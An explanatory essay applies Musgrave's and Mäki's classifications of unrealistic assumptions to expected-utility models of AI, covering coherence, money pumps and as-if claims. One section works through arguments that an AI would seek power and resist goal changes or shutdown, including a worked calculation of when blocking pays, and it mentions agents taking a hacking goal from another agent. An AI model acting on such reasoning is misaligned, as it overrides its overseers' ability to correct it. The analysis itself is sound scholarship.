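# Musgrave's negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions in expected-utility models of AI

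## What are Musgrave's three kinds of assumption, and what does an expected-utility model of an AI assume?

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that follows the theory, usually called an expected-utility maximizer, assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Economists have used the theory since the 1940s to describe consumers, investors and firms. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence later adopted it as a model of a very capable AI, and several well-known arguments that such an AI could be dangerous start from it.

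Critics object that nobody has ever trained an expected-utility maximizer. Developers do not write a utility function into a language model, its answers can change with the wording of a question, and it has limited computing power for each answer. Defenders tend to grant much of this and keep the model anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, concedes that perfectly consistent choice usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. He argues that if a powerful machine intelligence still wastes effort somewhere because avoiding the waste is too hard to compute, human observers will not be able to see the waste either, so it may make sense for them to treat the machine as consistent. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes the more modest claim that describing AI agents as having goals and beliefs is an increasingly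 useful way to predict what they do. This claim does not commit him to utilities.

### Three readings of one assumption

Economists had the same dispute about people and firms. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Milton Friedman (1966) answered critics who complained that businessmen do not really calculate how to maximize their returns. He argued that a good theory explains much by little, so it has to leave out most of reality, and "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". He judged a theory by whether it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand.

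A defender of the expected-utility model of AI could give the same answer, but it would not settle much. Friedman's test needs predictions we can compare with experience, and the predictions people most want from the AI model concern systems more capable than any that exist now. For now, at least, we have to judge the model of those systems by its assumptions.

The philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that the dictum runs together three types of assumption and is false of every one of them. María Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, reports the example. An economist writes "assume that the budget is balanced", and could mean any of the following:

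- Whether the government balances its budget makes no detectable difference to the thing under study. This is a negligibility assumption.
- The theory holds where the government balances its budget, and the economist makes no claim about other cases. This is a domain assumption.
- Suppose for the moment that the budget balances; a later step will drop the supposition. This is a heuristic assumption.

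The wording is the same each time, but different facts would show the economist to be wrong. In *Uskali Mäki's realist philosophy of economics*, Aki Lehtinen considers an economist who wants to know who bears a three-point rise in the value-added tax on groceries. The government's budget may well be unbalanced, which would make the model's assumption of a balanced budget false. But the economist who neglects the imbalance is claiming that it has almost no effect on who bears the tax, and that may still be true. In a good negligibility assumption, then, a literally false sentence expresses a true claim. Hannu Nurmi, in *The F-Twist and the Evaluation of Political Institutions*, notes that Musgrave credited Friedman with recognizing that the only way to find out whether a factor is negligible is to test the whole theory that neglects it, though it does not follow that the theory is better for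 being unrealistic.

An unrealistic domain assumption narrows the range of cases a theory covers. If few governments balance their budgets, a theory that assumes balanced budgets applies to few governments and is harder to test. Heuristic assumptions are the least clear of the three kinds. Caamaño Alegre takes Musgrave to mean that they are justified by leading, step by step, to a more accurate description. Nurmi complains that Musgrave asserts without argument that the dictum fails for this kind. Nurmi thinks the dictum has some merit there, because the hypothesis that firms behave as if they maximized returns accounts for a wide range of behaviour but is not literally true of firms. Later writers have tried to clarify the category, among them Uskali Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, and Frank Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*.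 Hindriks would replace it with assumptions that people make in order to make a problem easier to solve, or solvable at all.

An assumption can also change type while its wording stays the same. Isaac Newton knew that the planets attract one another, but at first he left those forces out because he considered them too small to matter. The Sun has about a thousand times the mass of Jupiter, the heaviest planet, so the omission did little harm at the accuracy astronomers then had. As their observations improved, the omission began to matter. In Caamaño Alegre's account, the negligibility assumption then became a heuristic one, a temporary first step to which Newton's theory of perturbations added the planets' effects on one another.

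Economists in some fields assume that there is no government, meaning that what governments do has no noticeable effect on what they are studying. If the effect turns out to be large, according to Nurmi, the economist may restrict the theory to situations where government activity is largely absent, and nobody may remark on the change. Musgrave conjectured that criticism regularly turns negligibility assumptions into domain assumptions and then into merely heuristic ones, and that people miss these changes when they don't distinguish the types. A theory can then keep the reputation it earned under a strong claim after its users have retreated to a weaker one.

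No published work seems to have sorted the assumptions in models of AI this way. The nearest precedent is Nurmi's paper, which grew out of a 1982 workshop and applies the scheme to the rational actor of political science, where all three uses appear. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook looked for the circumstances, perceptions and values that would make a person's observed behaviour rational, in effect treating departures from rationality as negligible. Where that search fails, an easy response is to restrict the theory's domain to disinterested actors, excluding people moved by altruism or ritual. Many other theorists build the models simply to see what would happen if actors were rational in some exact sense. Nurmi adds that critics who call the assumptions too restrictive often seem to have the domain reading in mind. Two people can therefore disagree about whether voters are rational while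 one attacks a claim the other never made. Something similar could easily happen with AI, since an experimenter who finds that a model makes inconsistent choices has shown that a statement in the theory is false, but has not yet shown that the inconsistency matters.

### The model and its theorem

In the AI version of the model an agent faces a set of available actions. For each action *a* and each outcome *o*, it has a probability *p(o|a)* that *o* will come about if it does *a*. It also has a utility *u(o)* for each outcome. It picks the action with the largest value of

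*EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) · u(o)*

where the sum runs over all the outcomes.

Yudkowsky illustrates the expected-utility sum with fruit. An agent values an orange at 2, an apple at 1 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take an apple from it and flip a fair coin, giving it one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 and the apple is worth 1, so the agent trades. The probabilities don't affect this decision, since either prize is worth more than the apple. They do matter if the prize on tails is a single plum. With a fair coin, the gamble is then worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.25, and the agent still trades. With a bent coin that lands heads one time in five, it is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the agent keeps its apple. The decision changes at a one-in-three chance of heads, where the gamble is worth exactly 1.

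Utility here is a scale for recording an agent's preferences, not a measure of pleasure or money. An agent prefers one option to another if it would choose the first over the second. Yudkowsky points out that doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, would not change the agent's behaviour. Utilities are therefore meaningful only when compared with each other, and it makes no sense to ask how much utility an agent has accumulated.

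Why should preferences fit a scale like this at all? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied the standard answer with a proof that they published in 1947. Their theorem is about lotteries, a lottery being a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms, then there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the expected utility is higher. The axioms are:

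- Completeness. For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and the same goes for indifference.
- Continuity. If it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that yields A or some third thing C to a gamble that yields B or C with the same probabilities. The shared chance of C makes no difference.

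The fruit example shows how the proof works. The proof assumes no numbers, only that the agent prefers oranges to apples and apples to plums. By continuity, there is some chance of an orange, with a plum otherwise, that the agent finds exactly as good as an apple. If that chance is one in three, the apple's utility is a third of the way from the plum's to the orange's, so if the plum is 0.5 and the orange is 2, the apple is 1. Any prize between the best and the worst gets its number in this way. In a complicated lottery, each prize can then be replaced with the gamble between the best and worst prizes that the agent finds equally good. Independence guarantees that the agent does not mind these replacements. They reduce the lottery to a single gamble between the best prize and the worst, and the agent wants the highest chance of the best one. That chance is the expected utility, on a scale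 where the worst prize is 0 and the best is 1.

The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms. It gives no reason to think that any particular person or machine does, and an agent that satisfies them need not do any calculations. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hospital administrator called Robert, who has a fixed budget, doesn't value money in itself, and wants to save as many lives as possible. If Robert succeeds, his decisions will look as if he put one consistent dollar price on a life, leaving aside projects too large for his remaining budget. He may never have thought of a price and may find the idea offensive. If he took every option that cost less than $500,000 a life, turned down every option above $600,000, and had none in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 would describe his choices equally well.

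Philosophers of economics would call the statement about Robert an as-if claim, meaning that he behaves as he would if the description were true of him. Lehtinen contrasts "economic agents consciously maximize utility", which is usually false, with "economic agents behave as if they consciously maximized utility", which may be true, particularly if some other process, such as evolutionary selection, explains the behaviour. For an AI, the obvious candidate is training. But an as-if claim is still about behaviour, and it can be wrong. Saying that the AI acts as though it had a utility function, rather than that it has one, avoids objections about what is written in the weights but doesn't answer the objection about inconsistent choices.

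### Coherence, optimization and fixed goals

The theorem covers only part of what people assume when they model an AI as an expected-utility maximizer. They assume that its preferences are coherent, meaning that they satisfy the axioms. They also assume unbounded optimization, meaning that the agent finds and takes the best available action, however much computation that requires. Finally, they assume that its goals are fixed, so that one utility function determines its choices throughout the period in question. People often make these assumptions together, but an agent can satisfy any two of them without satisfying the third.

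An agent with incoherent preferences might judge plans by speed and accuracy, and prefer one plan to another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. If plan X takes 10 minutes and gets 90% of the answers right, and plan Y takes an hour and gets 95% right, the agent prefers neither. It is not indifferent between them either. Cutting a minute from X makes the agent prefer the new X to the old one, but it still does not prefer the new X to Y, which it would if it had been indifferent. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and no single utility function represents them. The agent may still search every plan, always choose one that no other plan beats, and keep the same two standards forever. Whether incoherence harms such an agent is disputed. The usual argument for coherence is that agents without it can end up paying to return to where they started. For example,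 a diner might pay a penny in a series of pizza swaps and finish with his original slice.

A chess program fails to meet a different assumption, unbounded optimization. It cannot find the best move in most positions because there are far too many continuations to examine, so it looks some way ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and chooses a move on that basis. The model's other assumptions hold. The program prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, it can have perfectly coherent preferences over gambles among the three, and nothing that happens during a game changes those preferences.

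In practice this failure is hard to tell from incoherence. Someone who has only the record of a chess program's moves, and who infers its preferences from its choices as economists often do, may see it choose the better of two lines on one occasion and the worse on another, and its preferences will look inconsistent. To count the worse choice as a mistake by a player that wants to win, they need some further fact, such as the program's design or the observation that it errs less when it has more time. Such facts are easy to get for a chess program. They are much harder to get for a large language model, whose preferences nobody wrote down, so an inconsistency in its answers could reflect either incoherent preferences or mistakes in pursuing coherent ones.

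Finally, an agent's goals can change while everything else holds. Suppose that on Monday an agent values an orange at 2 and an apple at 1. It trades three apples for two oranges, a gain of 1. Someone retrains it overnight without warning, and on Tuesday it values an apple at 2 and an orange at 1. It trades the two oranges for two apples, a gain of 2. On each day its preferences satisfied all the axioms and it took the best trade on offer. Yet over the two days it turned three apples into two, and a person who saw only the trades might well conclude that its preferences were circular. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has no bearing on this, because it concerns preferences at a single time.

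It is not always obvious when a goal has changed. An assistant that writes poetry for one customer and tax advice for the next may have had a single goal all along, to do what the present customer asks. Levine mentions a case from July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face, which they got from another AI agent rather than a human. One could describe each of them as an agent whose utility function changed when the message came in, or as an agent with a standing disposition to take on tasks, which learned of a new one. The behaviour in the incident fits both descriptions. The descriptions differ on what the agents would do if someone tried to give them a different task, and much of the worry about AI depends on how they would respond.

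### What people predict from the model

The model became important in AI safety because of predictions that an AI will seek power, resist having its goals changed, and pursue a flawed objective to extremes. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, have argued for versions of these predictions. None of them follows from coherence alone, because the axioms don't limit what an agent may want. For example, an agent that wanted only to be switched off could satisfy all four axioms. Each prediction needs a premise about the agent's goals or circumstances in addition to the three assumptions.

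Power-seeking means choosing actions that keep more options or resources available, whatever the final goal. Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to one outcome, or right, from where it can reach any of three others. If an observer knows nothing of the agent's goal and thinks each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the observer should expect it to go right three times out of four. If going left means shutdown and going right means staying switched on, the observer should expect the agent to stay on, even if it doesn't value survival for itself, because most of the outcomes it might want require staying on. This argument depends on treating the possible goals as equally likely, but developers who train an AI are trying very hard to make some goals likelier than others. The agent also has to look ahead to the outcomes each branch makes possible, which takes some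 optimizing.

An expected-utility model predicts that an agent may resist a change to its goals because it judges the change by its present utility function. Suppose an agent's designers propose to give it a new goal, and its present function assigns 20 to the future in which it serves the new goal and 100 to the future in which it keeps the old one. If it has a 90% chance of blocking the change, and failure would leave it with 0, then blocking has an expected utility of 90 and the agent will block. With a 10% chance, blocking has an expected utility of 10 and the agent submits. So the model predicts resistance only where it is likely enough to work or where the agent would lose little by failing. The fruit trader above would have had the same motive if it had foreseen Tuesday's change in its values, since its later trade was a loss by Monday's values. This prediction covers only an agent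 that already plans well and already judges the future by its present goals. It therefore cannot show that an AI's goals stay fixed while its developers are still training it, though people sometimes assume fixed goals from the start because they expect a capable agent to guard the goals it has.

Levine's example of a flawed objective is a content recommender that its makers intend to benefit users, but they measure the time users spend on the platform. Material that leaves a person angry, anxious or misinformed can score well if it holds their attention. If utility is minutes spent, 61 minutes of misery score higher than 60 minutes of contentment, however great the harm, because the formula doesn't include harm. A recommender that compared a handful of items and showed the best one might do little damage, since the most harmful item would seldom be among them. One that searched everything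 it could possibly show, and every way of keeping people watching, would find the extreme cases if there were any. This prediction depends mostly on unbounded optimization, and partly on the designers' mistake of treating minutes as benefit.

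## How can one tell which kind of assumption is being made?

People who model an AI as an expected-utility maximizer seldom say which of Musgrave's kinds of assumption they are making, and the formula is the same in each case. Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, argues that a model therefore needs a commentary explaining what its user wants it for and how it is supposed to relate to the world, neither of which can be worked out from the equations.

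### Rewriting a false sentence

Mäki's method is to take an assumption that looks false, ask what its user is claiming by means of it, write that claim out as a new sentence, and check the new sentence instead. His example is "the economy is closed", which macroeconomists assume in many models. A closed economy has no exports or imports, and hardly any real economy is like that. But an economist who assumes it could be claiming any of the following:

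- Foreign trade has too little effect on the thing under study to matter for the purpose at hand (negligibility).
- The model applies only to economies with no foreign trade, or with so little that it makes a negligible difference (domain).
- The closed economy belongs to an early version of the model, and later versions drop it (heuristic).
- Assuming a closed economy makes the problem easier to solve (tractability).

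Any of these claims could be true of a country that trades a great deal, except perhaps the claim that its trade is negligible, which depends on the purpose. An economist who wants to forecast inflation as accurately as central bankers expect can more safely ignore foreign trade in the United States than in Finland, because trade has less influence on the American economy. An economist who needs only a rougher forecast can more safely ignore it in either country. Mäki suggests writing the purpose into the sentence, which turns "foreign trade is negligible" into a large family of claims, some true and some false. Similarly, "the AI's inconsistencies are negligible" is incomplete until we know what they are supposed to be negligible for.

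A model can serve purposes other than forecasting. Some economists build a model to show how a single mechanism works when nothing interferes with it. They can leave out a factor that would make a forecast inaccurate, as long as it doesn't affect the mechanism. Similarly, a researcher might want to predict what a particular AI will do next week, or to explain how an AI with a harmless goal could end up resisting shutdown. If the AI's choices are inconsistent, the prediction might be wrong while the explanation still holds.

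Domain claims often include a negligibility claim, since economists normally want a closed-economy model, for example, to cover countries whose trade is small enough to ignore. Domain claims also require judgement about particular cases. Mäki's example is a model that leaves out people's sense of fairness. Such a model may work well enough for many markets, but it clearly doesn't fit the labour market. He adds that economists seldom state their domain assumptions explicitly or test them systematically.

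### Facts about economies and facts about economists

Some of these rewritings defend a model better than others. An economist has to study economies to find out whether foreign trade is negligible or whether Finland falls within the model's domain. The economist can find out whether assuming a closed economy makes the algebra easier just by trying the algebra, and anyone can check whether a textbook drops the assumption in its later chapters. Mäki concludes that facts about the target, the thing being modelled, help to make negligibility and domain claims true, whereas heuristic and tractability claims are true only because of facts about how researchers work.

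He illustrates the difference with less respectable claims of the same sort. An economist might truthfully say that assuming a closed economy is a condition of publishing in a certain journal, or that it makes for beautiful models. Neither claim is a reason to believe what the model implies about inflation. "It makes the problem tractable" and "we will drop it later" are more respectable, but they aren't reasons to believe it either. If a negligibility claim is true, it replaces the false sentence, so the economist no longer has to defend anything false, whereas a heuristic claim leaves the false sentence in place. Mäki had earlier accepted Musgrave's reply to Friedman for every kind of assumption except heuristic ones.

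Heuristic claims about the future are weaker still. A modeller facing a sceptical audience may promise to remove an assumption in a later version. It is not clear that a promise can be true or false, so the audience can only judge how likely the modeller is to keep it. Mäki allows that such claims can help justify an assumption as part of a larger account in which many researchers build many models and improve them over the years, but someone has to give that account, and it has to be true.

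### One assumption, two reasons

In *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, Hindriks (2006) classifies assumptions by the modeller's reason for making them. A first-order assumption states that some factor is absent or has no effect. Each one is paired with a second-order assumption, which gives the modeller's reason for making it, such as that the factor is negligible or that the problem would otherwise be too hard. In Hindriks's version of Musgrave's argument, first-order assumptions can often be false without harm, but second-order assumptions have to be true. Two people can therefore use the same model and make different claims, because their reasons for its first-order assumptions differ.

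Hindriks found a case of this in the work of the economist Robert Hall. Hall wanted to measure the mark-up, which is the price firms charge divided by the cost of producing one more unit. Under perfect competition it is 1. Statistical agencies don't report the cost of one more unit, so Hall worked from an equation that, slightly simplified, reads

*growth in output = mark-up × labour's share of revenue × growth in labour + productivity growth*

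with output and labour both measured per unit of capital. Suppose that labour's share is 0.6, and that in a boom year labour grows by 2% and output by 3%. The equation has two unknowns. A mark-up of 1 fits if productivity grew by 1.8%, and a mark-up of 1.5 fits if it grew by 1.2%. Hall got round the difficulty by assuming that productivity grows at a constant rate, apart from random variation that has nothing to do with booms and recessions. If output grew by 1.2% in some other year when labour did not grow at all, then productivity growth is 1.2% a year and the mark-up must be 1.5.

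Hall wrote that in his view productivity shocks "are not an important source of aggregate fluctuations". Hindriks argues that Hall was therefore making a negligibility assumption. Supporters of real-business-cycle theory believe that productivity shocks are a major cause of booms and recessions. They could reply that the boom year was a boom because productivity growth rose to 1.8%, in which case competition may have been perfect. They could adopt Hall's assumption only to make the problem solvable, and might well refuse to do so even for that purpose.

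Classifying the assumption does not show that Hall was right. Hall himself reported some evidence that the shocks were not negligible, though he thought it far from definitive. Werner Roeger later avoided the assumption by subtracting one measure of productivity growth from another, which cancelled out the unknown rate. Using the same data as Hall, Roeger found substantially lower mark-ups. This suggests that something in Hall's method affected his estimates, though it could have been the statistical technique he had to use rather than the assumption itself.

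Hindriks pays close attention to wording. Hall also assumed that the mark-up stays constant over time, but there he wrote that his work "proceeds on the assumption", without saying that he believed it. Hindriks is inclined to call this a tractability assumption, though he admits that some of Hall's other remarks point towards negligibility. People who write about AI leave similar clues, which can be just as hard to interpret.

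Hindriks would replace the heuristic category with tractability. He thinks a realist, someone who wants theories to be true as well as useful, will want to remove any assumption made for tractability, because such assumptions are not even approximately true. Mäki objects that an assumption can make a problem easier without being temporary. An economist may leave a factor out because the mathematics is too hard with it in, and later discover that it has hardly any effect, in which case there may be no reason to put it back. An assumption can also be temporary for reasons other than tractability, as when a textbook starts with a closed economy because students find it easier to learn. Making the work easier is not itself a reason to remove an assumption, and economists who do remove one have usually come to suspect that the missing factor matters.

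Mäki seems to be right about this, and it affects how we should judge work on AI. A researcher who studies perfectly coherent agents because the mathematics is manageable has not promised to study incoherent ones later, so it would be unfair to criticize them for not doing so. We can still fairly ask why anyone should apply the results to a real AI.

### What "as if" can mean

Defenders of the expected-utility model often use the phrase "as if". According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), AI alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that advanced systems will act as if they were expected-utility maximizers. But in *Three kinds of 'as-if' claims*, Lehtinen (2013) shows that people use this phrase to make quite different claims.

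Sometimes the speaker knows that the description of behaviour is wrong but thinks it doesn't matter. An economist may say that people behave as if they optimized, while accepting that they don't, because the model's conclusion about a whole market would be much the same either way. In other cases the speaker thinks the description is about right because the causes it leaves out are weak. For example, it is about right to say that a cannonball falls as if it were in a vacuum, but wrong to say this of a feather, because air resistance slows a feather much more.

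People also use "as if" when a model describes behaviour correctly but attributes to people thoughts that nobody has. In Lehtinen's own model of elections, a voter might receive a signal of −0.298234 about the other voters and calculate that a candidate's chance of winning is 0.267543, which no real voter does. Lehtinen argues that the model is still realistic because tactical voters do weigh how much they care about each result against how likely it is, and the model captures this.

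Finally, the speaker may not intend any claim about thoughts. The game theorist Ken Binmore writes of a person who chooses as though she were maximizing expected utility. Her utilities only record her preferences, so he does not mean that she is trying to get more utility. His claim is true if her preferences satisfy the consistency conditions, whatever she is thinking.

"The AI behaves as if it maximized utility" is most naturally read as Binmore's kind of claim, which is true exactly when the AI's behavior satisfies the axioms. Lehtinen notes that a person who conscientiously calculates expected utilities can still violate the axioms through arithmetic mistakes. A language model that writes out probabilities and values before it answers might do the same, so its written reasoning would not establish the claim.

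A defender who concedes that the AI's choices are inconsistent may still mean that the AI is close enough to a maximizer for the purpose at hand, which is a negligibility claim. Lehtinen notes that, strictly, one would then have to say that the AI acts as if it were acting as if it maximized expected utility. The defender may instead mean that the AI resembles Lehtinen's voters, roughly weighing stakes against probabilities without computing a sum. An experimenter could investigate this by varying the stakes and the probabilities separately and seeing whether the AI's choices respond to both.

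Lehtinen holds that as-if claims never explain behaviour. Such claims also don't make hard problems easier to compute, because a system that always acts as if it had found the best answer must somehow produce that answer. Cognitive scientists sometimes describe people as if they solved problems that would take an impossible amount of calculation. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2018) examined five ways of reading "as if" in such descriptions and concluded that none of them avoids the computational difficulty.

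Lehtinen left the phrase "as if" out of his papers on voting because he worried that economists would misunderstand it. He argues that people can always say what they mean without it, so a reader who is unsure about an as-if defence of an AI model can try restating the defence without the phrase.

### A procedure for models of AI

Mäki's method and Hindriks's attention to reasons suggest a procedure for sorting an assumption about AI:

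1. Name the assumption narrowly. "The AI is rational" could mean that its preferences are transitive, that they satisfy all four axioms, or that it always finds the best action.
2. Name the prediction that the author draws with its help.
3. Find what the author says in defence of the assumption.
4. Rewrite the assumption as the claim that this defence would support.
5. Work out what evidence would make that claim true, and look for it.

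For "the AI has coherent preferences", the rewritings come out as follows.

| Kind | What the author is claiming | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | The AI's preferences violate the axioms, but too rarely or too slightly to change this prediction. | Violations small enough, in the situations that matter, for the prediction to survive when someone adds them to the model |
| Domain | The prediction is about AIs whose preferences satisfy the axioms, or come close enough, and not about others. | The prediction holding for those AIs. To be of practical use, the claim also needs such AIs to exist, now or later |
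| Heuristic | The model starts with coherent preferences, and a later version will do without them. | A later version that does without them |

A tractability claim would be easy to add and very likely true, since a single utility function is much easier to work with than a long list of preferences that may conflict. But for the reasons Mäki gives, we would learn little about any AI from it.

Some authors don't regard the assumption as false. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, separates idealizations, which their users know to be false from the start, from hypotheses, which people test and withdraw if they prove false. Many claims about advanced AI look like hypotheses. Riley Harris, in a summary of work by the philosopher Adam Bales, describes a common argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility because otherwise it could accept a series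 of trades that is certain to lose it something valuable. Predicting an AI's behaviour this way requires showing that AI will avoid such exploitation, that avoiding it means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what a maximizer will do. Bales argues that all three claims are false. Whether or not he is right, someone who reasons this way believes that advanced AI will have coherent preferences. Musgrave's kinds become relevant only if they give up that belief and want to keep the model.

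It can also be hard to name the prediction, because some people use a model without predicting anything. Mäki's example is the isolated state that J. H. von Thünen described in the nineteenth century, a flat and uniformly fertile plain with one town in the middle, where rational landowners would arrange their crops in rings around the town. A geographer can treat the rings as part of the explanation of real land use, or as a benchmark. A geographer who uses them as a benchmark might ask why land use around Beijing departs from them, and rivers, mountains and other towns would then explain the difference. An experimenter who scores a language model's choices against expected utility theory is also using the theory as a benchmark, so inconsistent choices would be a finding about the language model and not an objection to the theory.

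Other models only show that something is possible. Thomas Schelling's housing model showed how a city could become segregated even though none of its residents wanted that, but it didn't show that any actual city became segregated this way. The argument that an AI with a harmless goal could come to resist shutdown may be of this type. If so, pointing out that present AIs have inconsistent preferences does not refute it. But its author can't cite it as evidence that resistance is likely.

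Authors often give no defence of an assumption, or more than one. Hindriks found economists who gave two reasons for a single assumption, and each reason needs its own evidence. Robert Solow assumed that doubling every input doubles output. He left farming out of his data partly because the assumption fits farming badly, but he also called the assumption "practically unavoidable". If an author gives no defence, we can still ask which of the rewritings would be true, but we shouldn't assume that the author had that one in mind.

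*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), a work in theoretical computer science, classifies the idealizations in models of rational decision-makers using a scheme by the philosophers Alkistis Elliott-Graves and Michael Weisberg rather than Musgrave's. It also raises the worry that formalizing behaviour this way requires the agent to have a quantitative objective at all. This worry comes before any question of consistency, so we may need to classify the assumption that an AI has preferences before the assumption that its preferences are coherent.

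### A thousand trades

Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company and makes 1,000 trades of $100 each. On each trade there is a 0.1% chance that it lapses, choosing against its own preferences and losing $1. A lapse on one trade does not make a lapse on another more likely. A model that gives the agent coherent preferences leaves out the lapses.

If the company only wants to predict how much the agent will spend, it can safely use this model. The expected number of lapses is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the expected loss is $1 in $100,000. Even bad luck makes little difference, since the chance of more than five lapses is below one in 1,000.

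But suppose that a lapse can also do something irreversible, such as wiping the only copy of the company's records, and the company wants to know whether that will happen. The chance of getting through all 1,000 trades without a lapse is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one lapse is about 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the agent would have to lapse about once in 100,000 trades, a hundred times less often than it does. The claim that lapses are negligible was true of the spending but is false of the records, even though the agent and its lapses are the same as before.

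A defender of the model could fall back on the domain claim that it covers only work in which someone can reverse a lapse. Designers of AI agents already make a similar assumption. According to *Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (2026), they often treat an agent's wrong actions as recoverable, so that it can try again. This assumption is often reasonable for web browsing, running code or simulated environments, but designers rarely state it. If the company tested its agent in a simulation and then gave it access to the real records, the agent could leave the model's domain without anyone noticing.

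The defender could also call the assumption heuristic. The next step, adding the lapses to the model, took just one extra number, the 0.1%, but it was that easy only because the lapses were independent of each other. Another agent might misread its instructions in one run out of every 1,000, lapse on all 1,000 trades in that run, and never lapse in the other runs. Its average lapse rate would still be 0.1% and its expected loss would still be $1, so a company that has measured only the average rate cannot tell which of these agents it has bought. However, the second agent's chance of any lapse in a run would be 0.1% instead of 63%, and in a run with lapses it would lose $1,000, or 1% of everything it spends.

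## Are lapses from coherent preferences too small to matter?

Omohundro and Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would actually have coherent preferences, because an AI without them would waste its resources. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that no real machine can be perfectly coherent. Anyone who accepts both claims and still models the AI as an expected-utility maximizer needs a negligibility assumption, namely that the remaining violations are too small to affect the prediction.

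### The argument from exploitation

Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to act on any of these preferences. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The AI starts with A. It pays a cent to swap A for C, a cent to swap C for B, and a cent to swap B for A.
2. It now has what it started with and three cents less. If it values money, or anything that money buys, it is worse off by its own standards.
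3. Agents that violate the other axioms can also end up losing something for nothing.
4. Training, competition, the AI's developers or the AI itself will tend to remove behaviour that plainly wastes resources.
5. A sufficiently advanced AI will therefore satisfy the axioms, and will act as if it maximized expected utility.

Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Omohundro's example was a traveller who takes taxis in a circle around Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose. Yudkowsky repeats it in an article for the website Arbital, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (2015), where each ride costs $50 and the traveller spends $150 to return to Berkeley. If the AI above completed its cycle once a second, it would lose $2,592 a day, which someone would presumably notice.

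Step 3 needs a separate pump for each axiom. For independence, the Arbital article uses a simplified version of economist Maurice Allais's puzzle. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. But a 9% chance of $5 million is the same as a 10% chance of getting the 90% gamble, so anyone with both preferences violates independence.

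Two ten-sided dice and a switch can turn this into a pump. The dice produce a number from 00 to 99. One setting of the switch pays $1 million on 90 to 99, and the other pays $5 million on 91 to 99. The switch starts on the $1 million setting, and the player pays a cent to change it. The tens digit is then rolled first. If it is 9, the player faces a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays another cent to switch back. If it is anything else, the player gets nothing on either setting. Whatever the dice show, the player ends up one or two cents worse off than if they had left the switch alone.

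An agent that foresees the trades can avoid the simplest money pumps. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, considers a version of the A, B, C cycle in which only the final swap costs anything. The agent knows that if it holds B it will pay to get A back, so accepting B would leave it with A less a cent. It prefers C to that, so it swaps A for C and stops, having paid nothing.

Gustafsson avoids this by changing the order of the offers. The agent holds A and knows it will first be offered the chance to pay a cent to keep A and receive no more offers. If it refuses, it can swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, it can swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would accept the last offer, so refusing the middle one would leave it with C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept the middle offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave it with B, and it prefers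 A less a cent to B. So it pays a cent to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer. If small changes in its wealth don't alter its preferences, a longer series of offers can make it pay over $1 million.

Gustafsson wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, so he needs only one possible situation in which they lead to a loss. He says he does not assume that such situations are likely, or that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. Someone predicting what an AI will be like does need an assumption of this kind, and it has to come from step 4.

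### What people can detect

The Arbital article gives an example of why a machine with limited computing power can't be perfectly coherent. Suppose someone asks an AI how likely it is that a difficult theorem is true, and it answers 30%. They then ask how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma suggests a way to prove the theorem, so the AI now answers 40%. These answers are incoherent, because two statements can't be more likely to both be true than either one is on its own. The AI gave the higher answer because of what it had thought about, without any new evidence from outside.

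Yudkowsky therefore makes the weaker claim that humans won't be able to predict any specific, large violation. If a violation is simple enough for a human to predict, a powerful AI can find it too. If it is big enough for humans to care about, it probably sets the AI back enough to be worth removing. The claim is partly about the limits of human prediction. Similarly, a beginner at chess can't predict where a strong program will go wrong, although a stronger program may beat it by exploiting its errors.

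Whether the violations are therefore negligible depends on the test. Musgrave's test was whether an effect is detectable, and Mäki's is whether it matters for the purpose at hand. The two can give different answers. An insurer can't predict which houses will burn down this year, but it would soon go bankrupt if it set its premiums as though none would. Conversely, an AI might overpay one supplier by a cent on every order. Anyone with the invoices could predict this, but it would hardly affect a forecast of the AI's spending.

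A beginner at chess can ignore a strong program's errors when predicting the result of their own game against it, but someone betting on a match between two strong programs can't. So even if we can't predict when an AI will violate coherent preferences, whether we can ignore the violations depends on what we want to predict and on who or what else the AI will be dealing with.

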